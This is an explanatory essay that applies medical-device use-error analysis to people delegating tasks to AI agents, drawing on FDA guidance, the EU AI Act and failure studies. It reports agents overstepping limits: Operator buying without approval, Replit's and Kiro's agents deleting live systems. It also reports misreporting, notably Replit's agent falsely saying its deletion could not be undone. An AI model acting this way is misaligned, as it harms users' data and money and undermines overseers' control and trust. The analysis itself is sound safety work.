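# Anticipating use errors when people delegate tasks to AI agents

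## What use errors are and why they matter when work is handed to an AI agent

A use error occurs when someone does something with a product, or fails to do something, and this leads to a result they did not expect that could cause harm, where a fault in the product is not the only cause. The term is used in medical-device engineering, where device makers look for likely use errors while they can still change the design, revise it to prevent them, and then watch intended users work with the finished device. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, towards a goal a user has set. Agents create new opportunities for use errors because people can misjudge what an agent can access, what it will do without asking, or whether they can stop it.

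Some infusion pumps, which deliver fluids or drugs at a rate that staff program, need the patient's weight. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes screens that do not make clear which unit to use, so a user may enter pounds where the pump requires kilograms. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the pump then uses a weight more than twice the patient's real one. The pump has not malfunctioned, the number is a plausible weight, and nothing on the screen indicates that it is wrong.

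People make the same slip when no pump is involved. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a triage nurse who entered a 25-pound (11.3 kg) girl's weight as 25 kilograms in the electronic record. The girl received four oversized doses of a drug for a skin infection before her mother, a medical student, noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers. She came to no serious harm. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of 1,291 weight-related reports from December 2008 to November 2015. Those reports show that the mistake is ordinary, but they cannot give an error rate because nobody counted the weights that staff entered correctly.

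Suppose a manager has connected an agent to her email and calendar. She types, "Sort out Thursday's meeting, I can't make it," and expects a draft to review. The agent cancels the meeting and emails all nine people on the invitation, including two clients. She had given it permission to send mail weeks earlier, when she set up the account. Her instruction had two reasonable readings, just as "25" does in a field with no unit beside it, and nothing on the screen showed her which one the agent would act on.

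Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Scope covers both what the agent can access and what the user has authorised it to do, which can differ. In this case, the agent could write to anyone in the address book, but the manager thought she had authorised only a draft. Autonomy is how much the agent does before the user is involved again. An agent that drafts a message and waits has less autonomy than one that drafts and sends it.

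The user interface is everything through which user and agent interact, including prompts, plans, permission settings, reports, documentation and training. This broad definition comes from medical device practice. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency's main guidance on the subject for ten years, counts packaging, labels, training and the logic of alarms as parts of the interface, along with screens and buttons. The manager's interface therefore includes both the permission box she clicked weeks ago and the window she typed into on the day, and a designer looking for the cause of the cancelled meeting should examine both.

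### Why regulators write "use error"

Calling an event a "user error" attributes it to the person before anyone has investigated. The FDA's 2016 definition of "use error" doesn't mention carelessness. It depends on what the manufacturer and the user expected, whether device failure was the sole cause, and whether harm did or could result. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps* page still uses "user error", although its point is that many reported events trace back to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can themselves contribute to such errors.

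Some in the field go further and put little of the blame on users. Today's Medical Developments, a trade magazine, quotes an annex to IEC 62366, the international usability standard for medical devices, as calling use errors "the direct result of poor user interface design". Michael Wiklund, a human factors consultant quoted in MedTech Intelligence's *Medical Device Use Error*, estimates that the user is solely responsible in one case out of 100. His figure is a practitioner's impression from a webinar, and the annex reads more like a working principle than a finding. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples weighs against both claims. Several people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe, even though they have read the warning and understood the risk of infection, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA concludes that further changes to the interface would probably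 not help, and that the meter's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

The main reason to look at the design first is therefore practical. If an inquiry concludes only that the nurse was careless, the manufacturer can do nothing except ask nurses to take more care. The FDA's worked example of the weight error traces the error to an earlier cause, which is that users could not tell that the device accepted only kilograms. The manufacturer can then make the unit more noticeable and test whether the change works. An agent's developer who blames the manager for a vague instruction misses the same chance to find and test a remedy.

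The approach does not cover what device engineers call abnormal use, which is a deliberate act or omission, such as sabotage, that violates normal use and that interface design cannot reasonably prevent. Most failed delegations look nothing like this, although it is harder to say whether a particular one meets every clause of the use-error definition.

### The process in outline

The method runs in five steps.

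1. Describe users and settings: the manufacturer records who will use the device, with what abilities and training, and under what conditions, from a quiet clinic to a moving ambulance.
2. Analyse the risks: in a use-related risk analysis, the team lists each user task, the errors possible in it, the harm that could follow and the measures against it, and marks as critical any task that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all.
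3. Carry out formative evaluation: during design, testers observe people using mock-ups and prototypes to find the interface's weaknesses and the use errors nobody anticipated.
4. Apply risk controls: designers change the product to remove the hazard where they can, add safeguards where they cannot, and use warnings and training for what is left.
5. Carry out summative evaluation: intended users perform every critical task with the final design under realistic conditions, to show that it prevents serious use errors as far as practicable.

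The FDA calls the last step human factors validation testing. In practice, the steps repeat. If a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws in its final test, the FDA considers that test a late formative evaluation, and the manufacturer must fix the design and test again. Some risk, which device engineers call residual risk, remains after every reasonable control. The manufacturer has to show that it cannot practicably reduce this risk further and that the device's benefits outweigh it.

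Risk ordinarily combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but the FDA tells manufacturers to give more weight to severity when they decide which use errors to design out. Its reasons are that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and that many use errors are not discovered until someone observes simulated use. Developers of AI agents are, if anything, less able to estimate these probabilities, because their products have a shorter history of use. This extends the FDA's reasoning from medical devices to agents, since its guidance does not address general-purpose agents.

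### The legal status of the device guidance

The FDA has given advice of this kind for more than 25 years. It issued *Medical Device Use-Safety* in July 2000, published a draft replacement in 2011 and finalized it on 3 February 2016. The 2016 guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

Binding rules support it, though they are less specific. The US Quality Management System Regulation incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires the manufacturers it covers to include usability requirements among their design inputs. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall meeting on 22 July, records how the agency's staff interpret this requirement. Andrea Fiala, an engineer on the human factors team, said that the FDA neither exempts any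 type of device by definition nor singles one out for human factors work. She added that manufacturers subject to the design requirements must comply with the regulation and should follow their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test.

FDA revised its 2016 guidance on 3 August 2026. The new version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), keeps the title and stated purpose. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports from the revision's history table that FDA updated definitions, shortened the section on documentation, and removed an appendix containing a model report. The new definitions include "residual risk" and "use-related risk analysis", and the definition of abnormal use now refers to a conscious, deliberate act or omission. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes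 the update as the first since 2016 and finds the core expectations unchanged. The 2016 text is therefore still a sound guide to the method, but some of its terminology is out of date.

On 29 May 2026, the FDA issued a separate guidance on how much human factors information a manufacturer should send when it asks for permission to sell a device. According to the official Federal Register notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the guidance developed from a 2016 draft list of high-priority devices and a broader draft of December 2022. It is also non-binding, and the FDA set 1 August 2026 as the date it starts to apply.

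The FDA's final guidance on human factors information uses a flowchart to sort submissions into three categories, as Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, a regulatory specialist's reading for a law blog. The category depends on whether the submission modifies an existing device and, if so, whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. It also depends on whether there are critical tasks or, for a modified device, new or altered ones. The final version adds the question of whether the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls call for test data. Depending on the answers, the manufacturer sends a brief summary, a rationale for sending no test data, or a full report with a validation test.

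In one example from the town hall, a new single-use blood lancet involves critical tasks, but the FDA does not ask for test data because the interface is simple and resembles those of lancets already on the market. In another, an implantable pump needs a new study when its physician's programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a touchscreen tablet, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of known use errors. The category affects only what the manufacturer submits and does not lower the standard of testing during development. Lenz advises companies to be ready to share results with reviewers even where the guidance suggests they need not submit them.

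At the same meeting, Anthony Maiorana, acting lead of the human factors team, was asked to define a complex interface. He declined to give a fixed definition, noting that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means. The guidance gives programming, monitoring and multi-step selection as signs of complexity. Many agents would show all three if they were medical devices.

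Outside the FDA's own documents, the main reference is IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It describes a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating a device's usability as it relates to safety. The process covers correct use and use errors, which together make up normal use. Manufacturers can also use it to identify abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce its risks.

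A companion document on AI in medical devices is still being drafted. BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, describes a technical specification that would explain how to apply the existing standard to devices that use AI or machine learning. It would contain guidance but no requirements, and its drafters do not intend it for regulatory purposes. ISS's *IEC TS 62366-3 ED1*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute, shows that the working draft was approved in June 2025 for registration as a committee draft, the stage at which national bodies comment. The latest entry, DIN's *Medical devices* project page in Germany, lists it as a committee draft with a start date of 3 August 2026. A related specification on risk management for machine-learning devices came out in 2026, but according to the publisher's note in Singapore Standards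 eShop's *ISO TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, the technology behind most current agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

None of those documents applies to an agent that books travel or edits files. The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it applies across industries, but its heavier duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for recruitment, credit assessment and education, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose agent is not classed as high-risk merely because it is an agent.

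Much of the European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers high-risk systems, would look familiar to a device engineer. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and evaluate risks under both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial copy with the Act's definitions built in, defines that misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigations, and then supply information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, the organisation that puts the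 system to use.

The resemblance is weaker on testing. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. It does not require representative users or a list of critical tasks for them to attempt. The FDA, by contrast, treats validation as mainly qualitative. Its purpose is to find out which part of the interface caused an error and why, and the agency sets no numerical pass mark. Under the wording of Article 9, a provider could apparently complete its testing without watching anyone use the system, although it would then struggle to show that it had taken foreseeable misuse seriously.

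Article 13 of the AI Act covers the information that providers must give deployers, including instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight. Providers must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this duty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* and find an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers. Article 14 makes understanding a goal but does not require providers to measure it with users before release, as a device maker would.

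These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines.

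So neither the FDA's guidance nor these articles of the AI Act require the developer of a general-purpose agent to test it with intended users the way device makers test their devices. Developers who run such tests do so by choice or because a customer asked.

### The argument for carrying the method over

The argument for that choice has four premises. Each is a separate claim about agents and has a counterpart in device practice.

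1. Harmful misunderstandings are foreseeable. Before release, a developer can work out many of the ways in which users will misjudge an agent's scope, its autonomy or their own power to stop it, as a pump maker can work out that some users will think in pounds.
2. Design can prevent them. Changes to what the agent shows, asks, permits or can undo will stop many of these misunderstandings from arising, or from causing harm when they do arise.
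3. Realistic tests with intended users reveal them. People who resemble the agent's eventual users, working on believable tasks, will make the errors that matter where testers can see them, including errors the developer failed to predict.
4. The results still hold after release. What testers observe before launch remains a reliable guide to what happens once people use the agent for their own work.

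If all four are true, following the device method will reduce the harm an agent causes through misunderstanding, and the developer will have evidence of this before the first customer delegates anything to it.

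## When a failed delegation counts as a use error

The FDA's definition of a use error has four parts, and a failed delegation must meet all of them to count:

1. The user did something, or left something undone, that the manufacturer had not expected.
2. This caused a result that the user had not expected.
3. Device failure was not the only cause of the result.
4. The result did or could lead to harm.

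The list follows the 2016 wording, which probably still stands. The FDA repeated that wording exactly in its December 2022 draft on marketing submissions, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics, and said there that it would carry the draft's definitions into its main guidance. Research Collective does not include "use error" among the definitions that changed in August 2026. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* mentions only "abnormal use" and "use safety" as definitions that changed between the draft and the May 2026 guidance.

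The counterpart of device failure is agent failure, in which the agent does something its maker did not intend. The table applies the four parts to three reported incidents and one invented user. Replit's agent appears twice because its incident involved two separate events.

| Event | Did the maker expect something else of the user? | Did the result surprise the user? | Did the user's act contribute? | Was harm possible? | Classification |
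|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | No | Yes | Only by giving access, as intended | Yes | Agent failure |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Agent failure |
| Replit's user believes the data is lost for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Kiro takes down a service | Yes, according to Amazon | Presumably | Yes | Yes | Use error, and probably both |
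| A user turns off every approval prompt | Yes, if she ignores the maker's advice | Depends on what she understood | Yes | Yes | Use error if she misunderstood the setting; rarely abnormal use |

### Operator and the eggs

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser. Soon afterwards, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he gave it his address, logged in to grocery delivery services for it, and walked away from his computer while it searched. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered eggs priced at $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43. It told him about the order only after placing it, and gave the total as $19.68.

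Fowler asked Operator for a search and lost money when it made a purchase, so the result surprised him and did a little harm. But this was an agent failure, not a use error, because Fowler used Operator as OpenAI expected. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how users take over the browser to enter passwords, and it gives restocking groceries on Instacart as a typical job. OpenAI required close supervision only on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, so leaving the agent alone on a grocery site was also within its expectations. Operator, however, "should ask for approval" before submitting an order, and it did not. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

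Fowler also admits that he had not considered that his logins gave the agent access to his saved credit cards. He had authorised a search, but the agent could also make purchases. A working approval step would have made this oversight harmless, but OpenAI conceded that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The exposed cards therefore belong in a use-related risk analysis, even though this purchase was not a use error.

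### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

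Lemkin called the restriction a code freeze, but it was only an instruction in a chat. He concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and wrote that the agent had violated another freeze seconds after he posted this. Nothing separated the agent's development work from the live data either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. The company began to separate development and production databases automatically, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without risking users' code.

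Lemkin probably used the agent in a way Replit expected. Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding", meaning making software by describing it to an AI, and it promoted the story of a customer with no coding skills. Such customers will predictably type an order and assume the agent will keep following it. On the published account, the deletion was therefore an agent failure, but that account is incomplete because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The messages in which the agent "admitted" to panicking add little, since a language model's description of its own motives is weak evidence of what went wrong.

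Lemkin's delay in trying to restore the database is easier to class as a use error. The agent wrote that Replit's rollback function could not restore it, and Lemkin at first believed this. He later tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack criticizes him for the delay because Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The same passage refers to "your entire development environment", so even a careful reader might have doubted that it covered live data. Still, Replit had provided the function for users to try after an agent's mistake, and Lemkin's data stayed missing longer because he thought trying it would not help.

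This second event was an agent failure and a use error, because the agent's false report and Lemkin's failure to check it both contributed. It was also a close call, because he recovered the data. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA calls dangers that involve both use and device failure "overlap hazards".

### Kiro's inherited permissions

In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their cloud costs went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, although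 they normally would.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This departure from what Amazon expected meets the first part of the definition whether the engineer or a colleague set up the access, because the FDA counts people who install and maintain a device among its users. Nobody has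 published the engineer's account, but it is hard to believe that anyone expected a 13-hour outage.

The incident was more likely both a use error and a malfunction than a use error alone. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose a drastic remedy where a smaller one would probably have worked, and Amazon did not dispute the deletion. If Amazon is right that the agent did not malfunction, the incident was purely a use error.

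The accounts leave out what happened to the default request for authorization. The engineer may have approved the deletion without reading the request, turned such requests off, or had permissions that meant no request appeared. Each would be a different use error with a different remedy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) states that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which suggests that the agent evaded a control. The Financial Times report supports only the weaker claim that the engineers did not apply that control.

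### A user who turns off the prompts

Suppose a user switches off every approval prompt, despite advice on the settings page to do so only with files she wouldn't mind losing. She asks the agent to tidy her work folder, and it deletes a contract.

The IEC standard's definition of abnormal use, which the Johner Institute quotes, excludes even a deliberate act like hers if the maker could still reasonably control it through the interface. This maker still has reasonable controls to try, such as keeping the prompt for deletions or restricting the setting to a test folder. A user who rewrote the agent's software to remove the prompts would come much closer to abnormal use.

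Whether she made a use error depends on what she understood. If she thought the setting applied to edits but not to deletions, the lost contract surprised her and all four parts of the definition hold. If she understood the setting and accepted the risk, the second part is doubtful, because she did not expect this deletion but knew that one could happen without warning.

A deliberate violation that design could still prevent fits neither "normal use" nor "abnormal use" in the IEC standard. An article published by Medtec China identifies this gap and proposes new definitions to close it. Developers don't need to wait for those definitions, because the FDA's list of use-related hazards already includes inappropriate use that the manufacturer anticipated and could have made safer but did not. For example, a manufacturer that prints a warning beside a switch has clearly anticipated that someone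 might misuse it.

### What strains the definition

A pump's maker can list the mistakes a nurse might make in a weight field because the field accepts only a number. An agent accepts any sentence, so its maker may have no particular expectation about most of what users type. Taken literally, the first part of the definition then has the odd result that a maker would never find a use error if it expected nothing, and would find them everywhere if it expected perfect instructions.

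The FDA's list of hazards suggests a better standard, since it also covers uses that the manufacturer "could have anticipated but did not consider". An agent's maker can state what it reasonably expects users to know, check and decide, however they word their instructions. For example, it might expect them to know which accounts the agent can reach, or to read a plan before approving it. The maker can then test whether users meet these expectations.

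A second difficulty is that the agent chooses the steps. In the FDA's model of device use, a person reads the display, decides what to do and operates a control, then the device responds and the cycle may repeat. Fowler made a request, and Operator chose the shop, the eggs, the delivery speed and the tip. The user's role is mostly to grant access, set limits, watch, approve and stop the agent. Many use errors with agents will therefore be omissions. An omission is an error only if the user had a chance to act, and the user has no chance to stop an action that the agent finishes before anyone knows about it. Wang and colleagues, who built a taxonomy from 695 incidents, conclude that whether the user gets this chance depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model.

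The third part of the definition is also hard to apply to agents. The FDA associates traditional device hazards, such as electrical and mechanical ones, with failures that do not depend on how the user interacts with the device. An agent's behaviour nearly always depends partly on what its user typed or connected. If every such input counted as a cause, agent failure would almost never be the sole cause, and this part of the definition would exclude almost nothing. Fowler's purchase would count as a use error just because he had logged in. A workable rule is to count the user's act as a cause only when it departs from what the maker could reasonably expect. This rule extends device practice to agents, and the FDA has not endorsed it.

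The definition of harm also needs to be broader for AI agents. The FDA's 2022 draft defined harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That doesn't clearly cover an outage or a message sent to the wrong client, so an agent's developer would have to add loss of money, data, privacy and service.

### Delegation failure, over-reliance and misaligned behaviour

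A delegation failure occurs when an agent carries out a task differently from how its user expected. It requires neither a mistake by the user nor any harm, so it covers far more cases than use error does. The manager whose agent cancelled Thursday's meeting experienced a delegation failure. She also made a use error if the agent's maker could reasonably expect someone who wanted a draft to ask for one. A use error can also occur without a delegation failure, for example if she types the wrong date for a meeting and the agent moves it to that date, handling the request the way she expected.

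Over-reliance means accepting an agent's work with less checking than the stakes call for. This behavior can lead to a use error, though nothing goes wrong when the work happens to be correct. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's report about his database. People can over-rely even on a tool they distrust. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code.

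Misaligned behaviour is a fault in the agent. In the system card for a later version of Operator, OpenAI uses the heading "model mistakes" for actions that are misaligned with the user's intent and could cause harm. The egg purchase fits that description. A user can do everything right and still encounter such behaviour, so a clearer interface can limit the damage but cannot remove the cause. The agent that cancelled the meeting is a less clear case because it followed one reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction.

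### Does the label blame the user?

Amazon's response to the Kiro incident shows why people distrust this vocabulary. The company told the Financial Times, "This was user error, not AI error." The Verge ran the headline *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). Amazon was deciding who was at fault even though it had made the tool and pressed its engineers to use it. Employees had also told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely.

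The same dispute has arisen in consumer law. *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, a law article, argues that manufacturers should not escape liability by labelling reasonably foreseeable uses as misuse. It calls penalising consumers for such uses "little more than victim blaming". Makers of AI agents can claim misuse more easily, because they can nearly always point to a permission the user granted or a check the user skipped.

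Device engineers reply that a use error, in their sense, is evidence about the design, and that anyone who finds one should look for the feature that led to it. Amazon partly followed this logic. After blaming a user, it introduced staff training but also changed the system by requiring peer review for access to production systems.

Amazon also argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool. That is true of the permissions, but it leaves open whether an agent should inherit all of them from its operator. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should probably require peer review, "AI or not".

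The reply defends the method well, but it does not protect users from being blamed unfairly. A company can announce a user error without making the inquiry that would justify the term. Even after an honest inquiry, the developer may rewrite a warning and leave the faulty agent unchanged. When an event involves both a use error and a failure by the agent, the developer should record them separately and find a risk control for each. After Fowler's purchase, for example, OpenAI had reason both to make Operator request approval more reliably and to show users at login that the agent could spend from their saved cards.

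## What people misunderstand about an agent's scope and autonomy

A use error with an agent usually starts with something the user believes about it. The manager who typed "Sort out Thursday's meeting" believed she would see a draft, and had she known otherwise she would have typed something else. Seven beliefs of this kind recur in the published cases:

1. The agent can reach only what the task needs.
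2. A request authorises what it asks for and nothing more.
3. The agent will ask before it does anything serious.
4. A limit stated in words will hold.
5. The agent's messages show what it is doing and what it has done.
6. "Stop" will stop it.
7. Whatever it does, someone can undo.

All seven beliefs are sometimes true, which is probably why people hold them. If an agent has asked before each of its last twenty deletions, its user has good reason to expect it to ask before the next one.

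This list of misunderstandings is partly inferred, because the two largest studies of failed delegations classify what went wrong but don't measure what users believed beforehand. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the owner is surprised, we can tell that she believed something false, but we have to guess what it was. Several smaller studies from 2026 provide more direct evidence, because they asked people about their understanding or compared the limits people relied on with the limits the software enforced.

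### Two collections of failures

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drafted categories from 120 posts that described a delegation failure, then had a language model search larger samples for anything the categories missed. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts.

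| Group | Share of instances | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress; wasting resources; stopping too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction; departing from the expected course; planning unexpected work; not adapting to changed circumstances |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions, its environment, its tools or its sources |
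| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Expanding the task's scope; acting without asking; bypassing security controls; asking too often; leaving its role; giving sub-agents too much power |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence; agreeing against the evidence; excessive flattery or apology; grading its own work too kindly |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Disclosing data beyond what the user authorised |
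| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check without achieving its purpose |

Scope expansion makes up 7.5% of the instances, acting without asking 4.2%, and misreported actions 10.3%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent oversteps per hundred tasks. Coding communities dominate the collection, and people post about what annoyed them. The labelling also missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample of 95 posts, because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. The threshold suited their aim of covering many kinds of failure without estimating how common each is.

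Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases built largely on news reports. They identified 12 failure modes, which describe what broke down between the agent and the people using or encountering it. One incident can show several modes. They coded autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high in the other 242, where the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

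| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
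| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop or take over does not work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
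| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from its intended role over time | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that rising autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its kind. In a low-autonomy case of boundary violation, the largest mode with 261 incidents, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could look at the picture and reject it. In a high-autonomy case, Operator's egg purchase, the first thing the user saw was a charge on his card. Undetected errors change similarly. At low autonomy, the error is in a finished output that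 someone can still check, while at high autonomy the agent may carry it through several more steps.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record and do not show how common each failure is in use. They also acknowledge that some of the difference between autonomy levels may come from newer products or changing press interest, because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years. Many low-autonomy cases involve companion chatbots and voice assistants, which are very different from an agent that edits files.

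### What the agent can reach

An agent's access depends on the accounts, folders and access keys that someone has connected to it, often earlier and for a different purpose. Users focused on the current task may assume that the agent can reach only what that task requires. Any extra access does no harm until the agent makes a mistake, but then it determines how much damage the mistake can do.

Wang and colleagues describe how an AI agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and every backup stored at the same level in about nine seconds. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. It used an access token for Railway, a hosting service. Someone had issued the token for managing web domains, but it also gave the agent authority to destroy live data, and nothing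 made this apparent. The staff presumably thought the token covered only domains, since they issued it for that purpose and were unlikely to have knowingly given a test job the power to destroy live data.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) provides better evidence about what people believe. Yan used public bug reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, to reconstruct 30 episodes, and compared the limit each person had relied on with what the software enforced. In five episodes, the person had not known that the agent or tool could do a particular thing. One user's sign-in email address, which the software had passed to the model, appeared in ten saved changes to the code. Yan chose well-documented cases and classified them alone, so the study shows that such surprises happen and how, but not how often.

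Asking an agent what it can access is a poor way to find out. Agents' misstatements about their own tools make up 3.1% of the instances in MANDATE, and one Reddit user described an agent that denied being able to send email although it had a working Gmail connection. If that user had believed the agent, they would have underestimated what it could do.

### What a request authorises

People word requests as if the listener shares their sense of what the job includes. An agent has to work out the unstated steps, and it can take any step its access allows. For example, a user may ask an agent to change only one kind of file when the software lets it change all of them.

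In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs that his wife had taken over 15 years. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent attributes the loss to a script that should have removed an empty folder. If that is right, the agent made an ordinary mistake rather than interpreting its task too broadly. The mistake could reach the photographs because Davidov gave permission to delete only temporary files but did not restrict the agent to them. Afterwards he advised others to keep the agent away from "anything that is hard to repair", which suggests that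 he had not previously thought of the desktop as hard to repair.

Scope expansion, which MANDATE defines as an agent taking on work outside the task it was given, looks more deliberate. MANDATE has a separate category for an agent that leaves its role, as when one Reddit user wanted only advice and the agent started rewriting the document. Wang and colleagues count both as boundary violations, along with cases where users could not tell what the agent could access. Their definition refers to what the user "understood they had delegated", which is the closest either large study comes to describing a user's belief, although the coders had to infer that understanding from the source reports.

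Users also disagree about where a request ends. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the day's stated goals. Among the 34 people who decided on every action individually, 30 let the agent phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Approving an extra step when asked does not prove that someone thought the request covered it, but a developer who asks users what "plan my trip" authorises will evidently get different answers for a phone call and a public post.

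### When the agent will ask first

Many users expect an agent to ask before it does anything important. Whether it asks depends on the product's settings, the permissions they granted earlier and, in some products, whether a model classifies the action as risky. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines commercial agents, finds that commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails. A user who has seen an agent ask about one action therefore can't be sure it will ask about a more serious one.

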